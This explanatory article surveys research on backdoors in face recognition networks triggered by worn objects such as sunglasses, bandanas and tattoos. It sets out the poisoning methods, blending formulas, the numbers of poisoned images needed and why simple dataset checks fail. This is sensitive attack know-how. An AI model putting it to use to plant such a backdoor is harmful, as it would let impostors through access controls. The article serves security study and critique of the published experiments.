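# Worn objects as backdoor triggers in face recognition

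## What is a face recognition backdoor, and how can a worn object set it off?

A face recognition backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the photograph. The trigger can be an ordinary thing that people wear. Suppose a company replaces the badge readers at its staff entrance with a camera and a face recognition model. The model normally recognises employees correctly, but somebody tampered with its training photographs so that it identifies anyone wearing one particular pair of sunglasses as the same senior employee, who has access to most rooms in the building. The door will then open for anyone who wears those sunglasses.

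Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, describe an entrance much like this one and mention the Chinese internet company Baidu as one of the places already using face recognition instead of badges. The word backdoor comes from conventional software, where it means malicious code that admits anyone who types a secret password while the program runs normally for everybody else. Here the sunglasses act as the password. The backdoor has no separate code to find, because the behaviour is stored in the same parameters that recognise faces. The senior employee is the target identity, the person the model names when the trigger is in the picture.

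### How the model learns faces

A modern face recognition model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers collect photographs and label each with the person's name. The network takes in a photograph's pixels and returns a probability for each name. A formula called the loss gives a high value when the right name receives a low probability. The training procedure goes through the photographs many times, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

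Before that last step, the network reduces the picture to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The length of the list varies widely between networks. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) worked with one network that produces 4,096 numbers per face and another that produces 128. If training has gone well, two photographs of the same person have embeddings that lie close together even when the light or pose differs, while photographs of different people have embeddings that lie further apart.

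Identification means deciding which of a list of known people a face belongs to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* that a system can choose the name with the highest probability, or compare the new face's embedding with those of previously registered faces and choose the closest. Verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking. It can use a purchased network without retraining it for each new user. The staff entrance does identification, since the person at the door presents only a face. The models in Chen and colleagues' glasses experiments also did identification, as did those in the study of seven worn objects by Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*.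 In both studies, the model chose a name from a fixed list.

Security systems often set an acceptance threshold, because even the most likely name may be improbable. Chen and colleagues accept a prediction only if its probability exceeds 0.85 and treat anything lower as "not sure". A backdoor trigger must therefore make the system predict the name the attacker chose, and do so with high confidence.

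Few companies own enough photographs to train such a network from scratch. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) used a typical workaround in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They started with a 39-layer network that other researchers had trained on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities, kept its first 37 layers unchanged, and trained a new final stage on about 40 photographs per person. On photographs held back for testing, the new network was 97.43% accurate for a list of ten people and 96.75% for a list of 143. Engineers call this transfer learning, or fine-tuning when they also adjust some of the old layers. Wenger and colleagues did the same with three pretrained networks, replacing the last layer and fine-tuning the last two. The practice matters for backdoors because a company's own set of photographs is small, so a few dozen bad ones make up a much larger share of it than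 they would of 2.6 million.

### What the tampered photographs do

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is dirty-label poisoning. The attacker prepares photographs of various people wearing the sunglasses, labels them all with the senior employee's name, and gets these poisoned photographs into the training set. The attacker can use a real trigger, by photographing people wearing the glasses, or a pasted trigger, by using software to add a picture of the glasses to existing photographs.

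Wenger and colleagues write the training problem that results as a sum of two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The training set holds *n* clean photographs, each an image *x* with its correct name *y*, and *m* poisoned photographs *x′*, all labelled with the target identity *y*ₜ. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. If a photograph of a junior employee in the sunglasses is labelled with the senior employee's name, it adds about 3.0 to the sum when the model gives the senior employee a probability of 0.05, and about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95. Training therefore moves the parameters towards the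 wrong answer for that photograph in the same way it moves them towards the right answers for the clean photographs.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) point out in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that when the attacker does not control training, the engineers minimise the same loss as they would for an honest model, and the two sums only group its terms by where the photographs came from. The engineers would see a single loss value falling as usual.

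One set of parameters can make both sums small mostly because the sums seldom conflict. The clean photographs show people without the sunglasses and the poisoned ones show people with them, so hardly any image has to be matched to two different names. The sums would conflict if several employees already wore that very pair in their correctly labelled photographs. Across the poisoned photographs, the faces, backgrounds and lighting vary, and only the sunglasses always appear with the senior employee's name. A strong link from the sunglasses to that name therefore lowers the attack loss, and it barely raises the clean loss because the sunglasses do not occur in the clean photographs. Chen and colleagues add that deep networks have enough parameters to fit their training data very closely, including odd examples, and that what a network has fitted in training carries over to new pictures of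 the same kind.

The backdoor becomes tied to the object because the object appears on many different faces. Chen and colleagues contrast two designs. In the first, an attacker submits slightly varied copies of a single photograph of their own face under the target's name, and the model learns to misidentify pictures close to that photograph and little else. In the second, the attacker submits photographs of many people with the same accessory under the target's name, and the model learns to identify anyone wearing it as the target. The second design generally takes more poisoned photographs, since the link has to hold for people who didn't appear with the accessory in the training data.

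Wenger and colleagues tested whether learning a backdoor interferes with learning to recognize ordinary faces. They trained one network with a glasses backdoor and one without, and plotted the clean loss of each at several learning rates (how much each training step changes the parameters). The two loss curves were close. Any learning rate that trained the network well on ordinary faces also planted the backdoor, so an engineer would find it hard to spot by watching the training run.

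### Measuring a backdoor

The injection rate is the number of poisoned photographs as a share of all training photographs, *m*/(*n* + *m*) in the notation above. It can be low even when most of the photographs under one person's name are poisoned. Suppose the company has 100 employees with 40 photographs each, and the attacker adds 200 pictures of other people in sunglasses under the senior employee's name. The injection rate is 200 in 4,200, a little under 5%, but 200 of the 240 pictures in the senior employee's folder show somebody else. Guo and colleagues call this second share the class poisoning ratio. Anybody who opened the folder would notice the wrong faces. Dirty-label poisoning always has this weakness, so it matters how few photographs an attacker needs.

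Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test photographs that the model identifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of trigger photographs that it assigns to the target identity. A useful backdoor scores high on both, and Chen and colleagues aim for more than 90% attack success while clean accuracy stays above 95%. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg rebuilt the sunglasses backdoor on a public collection of faces from YouTube videos and measured 97.8% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. They had superimposed the sunglasses on the faces of 180 people, so the result is weak evidence that the attack works on someone wearing real sunglasses.

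The attack success rate depends partly on whether it counts trigger photographs of the target. Guo and colleagues exclude these photographs, because a model that names the target correctly has not made a mistake. Wenger and colleagues appear to count all ten of their volunteers. Their models with no backdoor still show an "attack success" of about 10%, most likely because one trigger photograph in ten showed the target. With a thousand people on the list instead of ten, this baseline would be practically zero.

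### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers call their assumptions about the attacker's access a threat model. Work on worn triggers usually assumes that the attacker can add photographs with labels of their choosing to the training set, but has no other control over training. Chen and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who does not know the network's architecture or parameters, has never seen the legitimate training photographs, and can add only a small number of extra ones. The attacker they have in mind is a dishonest or compromised member of the team that collects and labels the pictures.

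Wenger and colleagues first assumed a more capable attacker, who can photograph everyone on the model's list wearing the trigger. At the staff entrance, that would mean getting pictures of the entire workforce in the same sunglasses, which would be hard for an insider acting alone. The researchers then tested attackers who can reach only some of the people on the list or who add the object to photos with software.

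Guo and colleagues contrast this partial control with full control, where the attacker trains the model. An untrustworthy contractor hired to do the entire job would have full control and could, for example, rewrite the loss function to make the backdoor easier to plant. Guo and colleagues also separate dirty-label attacks, which they call corrupted-label, from clean-label attacks, where the legitimate trainer assigns all the names and the attacker can influence only the pictures.

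### Why it matters that the trigger is worn

Much of the research on backdoors uses a digital trigger, such as a small block of coloured pixels that software inserts into the image. This works well in a laboratory, but at the staff entrance the attacker would have to get between the camera and the model and alter the picture just before recognition. Wenger and colleagues regard that as a strong assumption that severely limits such attacks in practice. That seems right, because a person who can already rewrite the camera's pictures could skip the backdoor and send the model a photograph of the senior employee.

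With a worn object such as sunglasses, the attacker does not have to edit the image that reaches the model, because the camera records the object along with the face. The attacker needs access to the training photographs once, perhaps months earlier, and afterwards needs only the glasses. However, the trigger must still work when the wearer's head is turned or when there is shadow or glare on the lenses, conditions that do not affect a block of pixels pasted into an image. Measuring how well real objects do this requires experiments with real people, and only a few research groups have run them.

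### Printed adversarial glasses are a different attack

Glasses are also used in an older, better-known attack that is easy to confuse with a backdoor attack. The glasses in Sharif and colleagues' 2016 paper fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Their attacker cannot poison the training data and acts only after training is over. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters.

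With that knowledge the attacker computes a colour pattern for the frames. The attacker takes photographs of the person who will wear them, 30 to 50 in the physical tests, and draws frames of a single plain colour onto each. A program then calculates how a small colour change at each point would alter the probability the model assigns to the chosen target, adjusts the colours, and repeats this up to 300 times. In each round it also moves the frames a few pixels and turns them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern still works when the glasses slip. The calculation also favours smooth patches and colours that a printer can reproduce. Sharif and colleagues printed the fronts on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair and fixed them to real frames.

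Results varied with the wearer and the target. A model identified one of the researchers, a 41-year-old man, as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his images, but this fell to 48.48% with an acceptance threshold. Another researcher, trying to pass as the actor Clive Owen, succeeded in 16.13% of images.

This attack depends entirely on the printed pattern, which exploits sensitivities the network already has. In a backdoor attack, the glasses can be any pair from a shop, because the network learns from the training photographs how to respond to them. Chen and colleagues stress that printed frames have to be made afresh for each person, while different people can wear the same backdoor glasses. Removing every bad photograph from the training set would stop the backdoor but would not prevent attacks with printed frames.

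Printed patterns do not always have to be made for a particular wearer. In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues used photographs of 100 people to generate ten frame patterns that let 92% of the remaining people escape recognition by one network and 94% by another. But the researchers added these glasses to the photographs digitally, and the patterns only stopped the networks from recognising people as themselves. They did not make the networks identify them as anyone in particular.

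### Triggers that nobody wears

Researchers have also planted face recognition backdoors that respond to other physical or natural-looking signals. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used natural expressions such as a smile or arched eyebrows, with border checks in mind, where travellers may have to remove accessories. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) used makeup styles, which software applied to the photographs. Li and colleagues lit the face with LED lamps that flicker too fast for the eye to notice but leave coloured stripes in the camera's image. Their attack succeeded in up to 40% of physical trials when they allowed three attempts.

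## How were ordinary glasses first used as a trigger?

In 2017, Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, planted a backdoor triggered by sunglasses in a face recognition network. They wanted to find out whether an insider with only a few dozen photographs could make a company's network respond to glasses that anyone can buy. Most of their evidence comes from images in which software drew glasses onto faces. They also ran a much smaller test with five friends wearing real glasses, and the results were less consistent.

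The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes this work as the first exploration of physical triggers, although at about the same time Tianyu Gu and colleagues made a traffic-sign model misread a stop sign by sticking a yellow note on it. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) still used a particular pair of sunglasses as its example of a natural-looking trigger.

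### Drawing glasses onto a face

Chen and colleagues made their poisoned images from two pictures they found on the internet, one of black-framed reading glasses and one of purple sunglasses, and drew the glasses onto faces at several sizes. They call the simplest method accessory injection. Let *x* be a photograph of a face, and let *k* be a picture of the glasses with the same dimensions, transparent everywhere except where there is frame or lens. For row *i* and column *j*, let *c* be 1 where the glasses cover the face and 0 where their picture is transparent. The edited photograph *x′* then has the pixel

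$$x'_{i,j}=c_{i,j}\,k_{i,j}+(1-c_{i,j})\,x_{i,j}$$

The glasses replace the part of the face they cover and leave the rest unchanged. A colour pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. If a skin pixel under the eye is (200, 150, 120) and the lens pixel that goes over it is (90, 40, 120), the edited pixel is also (90, 40, 120). A pixel on the chin keeps its old values because *c* is 0 there.

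To make the glasses harder for an inspector to see, Chen and colleagues devised blended accessory injection, which mixes the glasses with the face underneath:

$$x'_{i,j}=\alpha\,c_{i,j}\,k_{i,j}+(1-\alpha\,c_{i,j})\,x_{i,j}$$

The blend ratio α runs from 0, where the glasses are invisible, to 1, where they are solid and the formula is the same as accessory injection. The training images use α = 0.2. For the patch of skin under the eye, red becomes 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 200 = 178, green becomes 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 150 = 128, and blue stays at 120. The new pixel, (178, 128, 120), could pass for a light shadow. When the attacker uses the backdoor, α is 1 and the pixel is (90, 40, 120), roughly what a camera would record if the person were wearing the glasses.

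A network that has learned to respond to faint glasses will usually respond more strongly to solid ones, because solid glasses change the image in the same direction by a larger amount. In training, the glasses lowered the red and green values of that pixel by 22 each. In use, they lower both by 110, which is five times as much. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when they blended a picture of random noise over whole photographs. With 115 poisoned images at a training ratio of 0.2, the attack succeeded 1.83% of the time when they showed the model noise at a ratio of 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5.

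Blending hides the glasses, but the face in each poisoned picture still doesn't match its label, so an inspector who compares pictures with labels can still find the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Learning* raises this objection to all attacks that use mislabeled pictures.

### The faces and the network

The faces came from Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces*, which contains 3,425 YouTube videos of 1,595 people, or about two videos per person. The videos average 181 frames. Chen and colleagues used a version called YouTube Aligned Faces, in which software has already extracted the frames and aligned the faces. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. Many of these images must look almost the same, because they are frames from a few thousand short clips.

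They divided the images into a training set, a set for making poisoned images, and a test set with ten images per person. No image appears in more than one set, to simulate an attacker who has never seen the company's training photographs. The simulation is only approximate. There are about two videos per person, so frames from the same clip probably ended up in all three sets, giving the attacker pictures very similar to the company's. A real insider might have to use photographs of other people, taken with other cameras.

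The main network was DeepID, a nine-layer face recognition network that they trained from scratch on images of 47 by 55 pixels. In each pass over the data they drew 90 images per person, or 115,470 in all, because some people had far more frames than others. They made 450 passes and kept the version that did best on the test images. Without poisoning, it was 97.83% accurate. They counted an attack as a success only above the 0.85 acceptance threshold.

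The paper gives its numbers of poisoned images as 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154, which match 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, rounded down. Even 57 images were enough, though they are only about one in 10,000 of the whole collection. Training draws 90 images per person in each of its 450 passes, which helps to explain why. An average person in the collection has about 470 images, so 57 more make up at least a tenth of the target's folder. If the target has an average number of images, about ten of the 90 that the network is shown under that name in each pass are of somebody else in the glasses.

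### Results with drawn glasses

With solid glasses of medium size, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of around 90% for both the purple sunglasses and the black frames. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%, so checking accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the backdoor. Other glasses that Chen and colleagues tried did not set it off. The attack that used a single photograph as the trigger, instead of an object, needed only five poisoned images and succeeded in all ten repetitions.

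Chen and colleagues found that when the glasses were faint, the black frames needed about ten times as many images as the purple sunglasses. At a blend ratio of 0.2, 57 images were enough for the medium purple sunglasses to pass 90% success. (The paper contradicts itself about the other sizes, naming the large sunglasses in one place and the small ones in another.) The large black frames reached only 7.25% with 57 images, and the medium black frames reached 22.13% with 115. It took 577 images for every pattern to pass 90%.

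Their explanation is that the sunglasses cover a larger area around the eyes, so poisoning changes more of the picture and the network can more easily connect the change with the target's name. This fits the results, but solid black frames worked about as well as solid sunglasses, so thin frames failed only when they were also faint. In a 47-by-55-pixel image, the frames are perhaps one or two pixels thick. At a ratio of 0.2, each of those pixels shifts only slightly, often over a dark eyebrow or an eyelid that already varies from face to face.

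The drawn glasses were an easy test in one respect, since the trigger had nearly the same pixels in nearly the same place every time. The software put the same image on already aligned faces in both training and testing. *Fine-Pruning* reproduced the result with the same kind of network and the same number of people, but with at least three times as many poisoned images.

### Five friends and two pairs of glasses

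For the test with real glasses, Chen and colleagues used black sunglasses and reading glasses with red frames. They photographed five friends wearing each pair from five angles, which produced 50 unedited photographs.

They ran the experiment five times for each pair of glasses, leaving out a different friend each time and testing on the five photographs of that friend wearing the glasses. They added the other four friends' 20 photographs to the training set under the target's name. Under the same name, they added between 0 and 180 images from the YouTube collection onto which software had drawn the same glasses, at medium size and with the faint blend. The total number of added images therefore ranged from 20 to 200. The model was never trained on the face of the person it was tested on, as would be the case if an outsider borrowed the sunglasses and walked up to the staff entrance.

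The sunglasses reached a 100% success rate for two of the five friends, Person 2 and Person 3, once the training set held 40 poisoned images, 20 real and 20 edited. For the other three, the rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. The red reading glasses did worse. Chen and colleagues report that with 80 poisoned images, the success rate was "at least 20%" for every friend.

Each friend had five test photographs for each pair, so a success rate of "at least 20%" means that the model named the target in at least one of the five. Chen and colleagues conclude that for any person there is at least one angle from which the reading glasses work, and that this makes the attack a severe threat. An attacker who can try several times at the door, turning their head a little each time, could make use of one good angle. But they would not know beforehand which angle it was, and success in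 one photograph does not show that another taken from the same position would work too.

Five photographs are also very few for estimating a rate. If each photograph were an independent try with the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 72% for one success in five, and from about 48% to 100% for five in five. A friend at 100% and a friend at 80% differ by a single photograph, which may have failed because of a reflection on a lens or how the glasses sat on the nose. The paper does not explain why results differed between people. Wenger and colleagues later rightly described its results with glasses as mixed and its set of images as small.

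A few photographs were taken from such extreme angles that they showed little more than the side of the glasses, but some of these still triggered the backdoor. Success rates were higher when the researchers repeated the test with the glasses fully visible in the edited images instead of faint, and 20 to 40 poisoned images were then enough to create backdoors that real glasses could trigger. Even so, the success rate for Person 4 in the reading glasses was no higher than 40% with 200 poisoned images.

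The reading glasses probably did worse because, like the faint black frames, they change little of the picture. The test with real glasses adds some support for this. The drawn sunglasses were purple and the drawn reading glasses had black frames, while the real sunglasses were black and the real reading glasses had red frames. The sunglasses did better both times, so colour is unlikely to be the main cause. Dark lenses also cover the eyes, which leaves the network less of the wearer's face to use, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the area covered.

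### Why real and edited photographs?

Chen and colleagues found that the faint-glasses attack worked with real glasses only if the attacker added both real and edited photographs. They do not say why, but there are plausible reasons for needing each kind.

A network trained only on edited images learns the glasses as a flat picture, seen from the front and always under the same light. Real glasses turn with the head, cast shadows on the cheeks and pick up reflections, and the frame looks different from the side. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that backdoor attacks become much weaker when the trigger's appearance or position differs between training and use. In the experiment with friends, the edited glasses were also nearly transparent, unlike the real ones. The 20 real photographs gave the network examples of how real glasses look on camera.

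Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, tried to get the same variety by computer. They used images of 100 people from the same YouTube collection and VGG-Face, a larger face recognition network whose first layers somebody else had already trained. Poisoned images made up 0.5% of the total. At every training step, each poisoned image had a 50% chance of being randomly changed in size, viewing angle, rotation and brightness, with added noise. Under what they call complex physical conditions, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with these changes and less than 11% of the time without them. Applying new changes at each step requires control over the training, but the insider Chen and colleagues had in mind only adds photographs. The insider could make varied copies beforehand, though that would mean adding more images.

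Real photographs alone have the opposite weakness. A network can fit 20 pictures of four people by learning their faces, or the room they stood in, without learning much about the glasses. The edited images put the glasses on up to 180 other faces against other backgrounds, so the glasses were the only thing all the pictures had in common.

Attackers do not always need both kinds of image. Wenger and colleagues trained models only on edited images, with sunglasses or a bandana digitally added to photographs of their volunteers, and found that the real objects set off the backdoor about as well as the digital ones. Their conditions were easier for the attacker in several ways. They cut the added object out of a photograph of the real one and overlaid it at full opacity, the model had already been trained on the volunteers' faces, and poisoned images made up as much as 40% of the training set.

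The insider at the staff entrance loses part of the benefit of blending by having to add real photographs. Software can make drawn glasses faint, but the 20 camera photographs show four strangers in clearly visible sunglasses, and all 20 are in the senior employee's folder.

### What a company could check

Chen and colleagues also asked whether simple precautions would stop these attacks. One is to count the images under each name and look for a name with too many. This would not have worked for the YouTube collection, because the counts were already very uneven. According to Tel Aviv University, the shortest clip has 48 frames and the longest has 6,070, so 57 extra images under one name would go unnoticed. They would be obvious at a company that holds 40 photographs of every employee.

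Another precaution is to look for unusual pictures. The researchers averaged all the training images pixel by pixel, measured how far each image was from that average, and threw out the 5% furthest from it. This removed none of the poisoned images from either the attack with a single photograph or the one with faint glasses. This is unsurprising, since faint glasses change a small part of the picture by a small amount, and ordinary differences in background and lighting are much larger. The researchers do not report the same check on solid sunglasses.

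The study also did not test whether a person looking through the folder would notice the poisoned images. For an average target with 57 poisoned images, a reviewer who looked at 20 random pictures would see about two of the wrong person, and would miss them all about one time in ten. An insider would have to count on nobody checking, which is quite possible in a collection of 600,000 images.

### Starting from a pretrained network

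The last precaution was to start from a network that had learned faces from clean photographs. Chen and colleagues used VGG-Face, the network trained on celebrity faces that Sharif and colleagues had adapted for their printed glasses. They likewise trained only a new final layer, but on the poisoned set, so the attacker could influence only the last step, where the network turns its description of a face into a name. On clean test images this model was 99.56% accurate, better than DeepID.

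With the drawn purple sunglasses at medium size, this made the attack harder:

| Network | Glasses in the training images | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID, trained from scratch | solid | 57 | about 90% |
| VGG-Face, pretrained | solid | 115 | 86.30% |
| VGG-Face, pretrained | solid | 230 | 93.13% |
| DeepID, trained from scratch | faint | 57 | above 90% |
| VGG-Face, pretrained | faint | 577 | 85.44% |
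| VGG-Face, pretrained | faint | 1,154 | 95.12% |

To pass 90%, the attacker needed two to four times as many solid images and ten to twenty times as many faint ones. Chen and colleagues point out that even 1,154 images are few compared with the whole training set. But all of them are labeled as one person, and an average target has only about 470 real images, so roughly seven in ten pictures under that name would show somebody else.

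One likely reason the attack needed more poisoned images is that celebrities appear in photographs both with and without sunglasses. A network trained to recognise them either way gives sunglasses little weight, and the final layer can use only the features it receives from earlier layers. Pretraining does not always make the attack harder, though. When the researchers blended random noise over whole images instead of adding glasses, 11 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 99.86%, a tenth of the number they had used against DeepID.

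Chen and colleagues concluded that the pretrained layers also gave no additional protection against the physical attack, which used real glasses. With the edited images at the faint setting, Person 5 in the red reading glasses reached 100% on VGG-Face with 20 poisoned images, but did not reach 100% on DeepID with 200. With solid edited images, Person 4 in the reading glasses reached 80% on VGG-Face with 40 poisoned images, compared with 40% on DeepID with 200.

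The paper does not discuss that the two models differ in image size as well as pretraining. VGG-Face takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 19 times as many pixels as DeepID's, so it can pick up a thin red frame much more easily. The experiment therefore does not show which of the two differences helped the attacker.

Person 5's result also raises a doubt about whether the model had learned to recognize the glasses or the setting of the photographs. The 20 poisoned images were all real photographs, with no edited ones added. The researchers probably photographed all five friends in the same room with the same camera, so the 20 training photographs and the five test photographs may have had more in common than the glasses. A network able to detect the setting could have associated it with the target's name. Photographs of the same friends in the same place without glasses would have settled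 the question, but Chen and colleagues do not report any. The doubt is smaller for DeepID, because there the 20 real photographs did not work well until the researchers added edited images, which had only the glasses in common with the friends' photographs.

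## Which worn objects work as triggers, and which do not?

Chen and colleagues tested only two pairs of glasses on five friends, so they could not say much about which kinds of object make good triggers. Wenger and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, compared seven objects that anyone can buy and wear on or near the face. Sunglasses worked on every network they tried and hardly affected recognition of ordinary photographs. A bandana did almost as well. Small objects stuck to the skin usually worked too, but some networks made more mistakes on ordinary faces. Clip-on earrings were a poor trigger.

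### Ten volunteers and seven objects

The researchers tested coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one outlined and one filled in), white tape, a bandana and earrings. They could not try everything, so they picked objects that varied in size, colour and position on the face.

Six of the ten volunteers were white, three were Asian and one was Black; six were women and four were men. The researchers used a Samsung Galaxy S9 phone to photograph each person with each object and without any, indoors and outdoors, against various backgrounds. The final images measure 224 by 224 pixels. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 have no trigger and 2,670 have one. That is about 38 photographs of each person in each object, compared with five for Chen and colleagues.

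The university's institutional review board, which vets research on people, approved the work. All ten volunteers gave written consent, and the researchers kept the pictures on a secure server and used them only for their own models. Keeping the pictures private protects the volunteers, but it means other groups cannot rerun the experiment on the same faces.

The version of the study that Wenger and colleagues published at a computer vision conference in 2021 reports seven accessories. Some later papers, including *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026), give nine, which is the number in an earlier version of the preprint that appeared in 2020 as *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*.

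### How they trained and tested the models

Wenger and colleagues used three network designs, VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50, which differ in how many layers they have and how the layers connect. They first trained each one on large public collections of faces, where it reached 81% to 83% accuracy. After they adapted the last layers to the volunteers, the models were 99% to 100% accurate without poisoning, though telling ten people apart is much easier than the original task.

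For training they used 80% of the photographs without a trigger, about 428, and kept the other 107 or so for testing clean accuracy. They then randomly picked photographs of volunteers wearing one of the objects, labelled them all with the target's name, and added them until they made up a quarter of the training set, or about 143 photographs (an injection rate of 0.25). They also tried lower rates. They used the remaining photographs with that object, roughly 240, to measure attack success. Because the training set was small, they also made extra copies of its pictures by flipping them, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to a tenth of their width or height.

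Selecting the poisoned photographs at random made the test easier for the attacker than Chen and colleagues' test on unfamiliar faces. The 143 poisoned photographs would normally include about 14 of each volunteer, so the networks had already been trained on pictures of the test subjects wearing the same object. The results therefore apply best to an employee who has planted pictures of themselves and their colleagues, and less well to an outsider who borrows the sunglasses.

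Some people may be easier to impersonate than others, so the researchers trained ten models for each combination of object and network, each with a different volunteer as the target, and reported the average and standard deviation. With seven objects and three networks, this made 210 backdoored models.

The untampered models have an average "attack success rate" of 10%, which would be the same however accurate they were. Each photograph gets exactly one of ten names, so the rates for the ten possible targets add up to 100%. The spread between targets is more informative, and it was at most one percentage point. The models therefore gave all ten names about equally often, as they would if they mostly recognised people correctly.

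Counting photographs of the target also slightly inflates the reported success rates of weak triggers. If the model always identifies the target correctly, a reported rate of 58% means the attack worked on about 53% of the photographs of the other nine people. The difference is negligible for strong triggers.

### The seven objects compared

The table gives the averages at an injection rate of 0.25.

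| Object | VGG16: attack success | VGG16: clean accuracy | DenseNet: attack success | DenseNet: clean accuracy | ResNet50: attack success | ResNet50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered model) | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 99% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
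| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 98% | 81% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Earrings | 69% | 92% | 85% | 63% | 58% | 89% |

Chen and colleagues' standard for a working trigger is more than 90% attack success with clean accuracy above 95%. Only the sunglasses meet it on all three networks. On VGG16, every object except the earrings meets it. On ResNet50, the sunglasses, the bandana and the tape do. On DenseNet, only the sunglasses do, although the bandana narrowly misses.

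The sunglasses backdoor never lowered clean accuracy by more than a percentage point compared with the untampered model. Its lowest attack success rate was 94%, on DenseNet. These results agree with the test on five friends and are much stronger evidence, because they come from hundreds of photographs instead of 25.

**Bandana.** The bandana had the most consistent attack success, at 98% or 99% on every network. It did not reduce clean accuracy on VGG16 or ResNet50, but it reduced it by six points on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues nevertheless summarize the effect on ordinary photographs as negligible. The bandana and the sunglasses are the two largest objects in the set, and they held up best when the researchers degraded the test images. The wearer can put either on just before reaching the camera, but a guard could ask them to take it off.

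**Stickers and tattoos** set off the backdoor in 95% to 100% of photographs, but on DenseNet and ResNet50, accuracy on photographs without the trigger fell to between 90% and 93%. With about 107 test photographs, 90% means about eleven mistakes, where an untampered model makes one or none. If a camera at a staff entrance misidentified one employee in ten, people would complain and someone would investigate the model, probably before the attacker had much use of it.

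The outline and filled-in tattoos gave results within one point of each other on every network, so the amount of ink seems not to matter. It is less clear why small objects on the face lower accuracy. A likely reason is that a small mark is harder for the network to detect, so it partly learns the faces in the poisoned photographs instead. It then identifies those faces as the target when they appear without the mark. Wenger and colleagues offer this explanation for the earrings but don't discuss it for the stickers and tattoos.

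The loss also varied by network, and VGG16 lost only a point or two. The researchers chose a separate learning rate for each network, from 0.00001 for VGG16 to 0.01 for DenseNet, so the difference may come from the training settings as much as from the network's design.

White tape had an attack success rate of only 81% on DenseNet. The standard deviation across the ten targets was eight points, so the rate was probably close to 70% for some of them. Wenger and colleagues write in their introduction that every object except the earrings had a success rate of over 90%, which is true of VGG16 and ResNet50 but not of DenseNet.

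The tape was also the weakest of the other six objects in a second test on VGG16, where the researchers mixed their volunteers with 65 public figures and always chose a public figure as the target. The sunglasses reached 100%, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98%, the outline tattoo 97%, the stickers 85% and the tape 68%. A plain white strip may look too much like a bright patch of skin or a reflection, though nobody has tested this. An attacker would have little reason to choose tape over sunglasses, which are more dependable and would attract less attention.

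Earrings had the lowest attack success of any object on VGG16 and ResNet50, at 69% and 58%. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, an area that contributes little to these networks' predictions. Size is an unlikely reason, because the tattoos are about as small and worked better.

The earrings are also the worst object on DenseNet by a wide margin, even though their attack success of 85% is higher than the tape's 81%. Clean accuracy fell to 63%, so the model got more than a third of ordinary photographs wrong. When models with an earring backdoor misidentify an ordinary face, they tend to give it the target's name, according to Wenger and colleagues. Some of the 85% must therefore come from the model naming the target too readily, whether or not anyone is wearing earrings. A model that gave everyone the target's name would have 100% attack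 success but 10% clean accuracy, and it would be useless to the attacker, so the two figures have to be read together.

### A fake beard and other worn objects

Few groups have since photographed real people to test further objects. Dao, Doan and Wong at VinUniversity in Hanoi made the largest such collection. With the approval of a local review board, they spent a month photographing ten Asian volunteers. They took 3,344 pictures without a trigger and 9,790 with one of seven objects: earrings, a fake beard, a headband, a hat, a sticker, sunglasses or a face mask. That is about 140 photographs of each person with each object, nearly four times as many as in Chicago. They then added pictures of 90 public figures, bringing the total to 100 people and 12,675 photographs without a trigger. They have released their code and a second collection, of animals, but not the photographs of faces.

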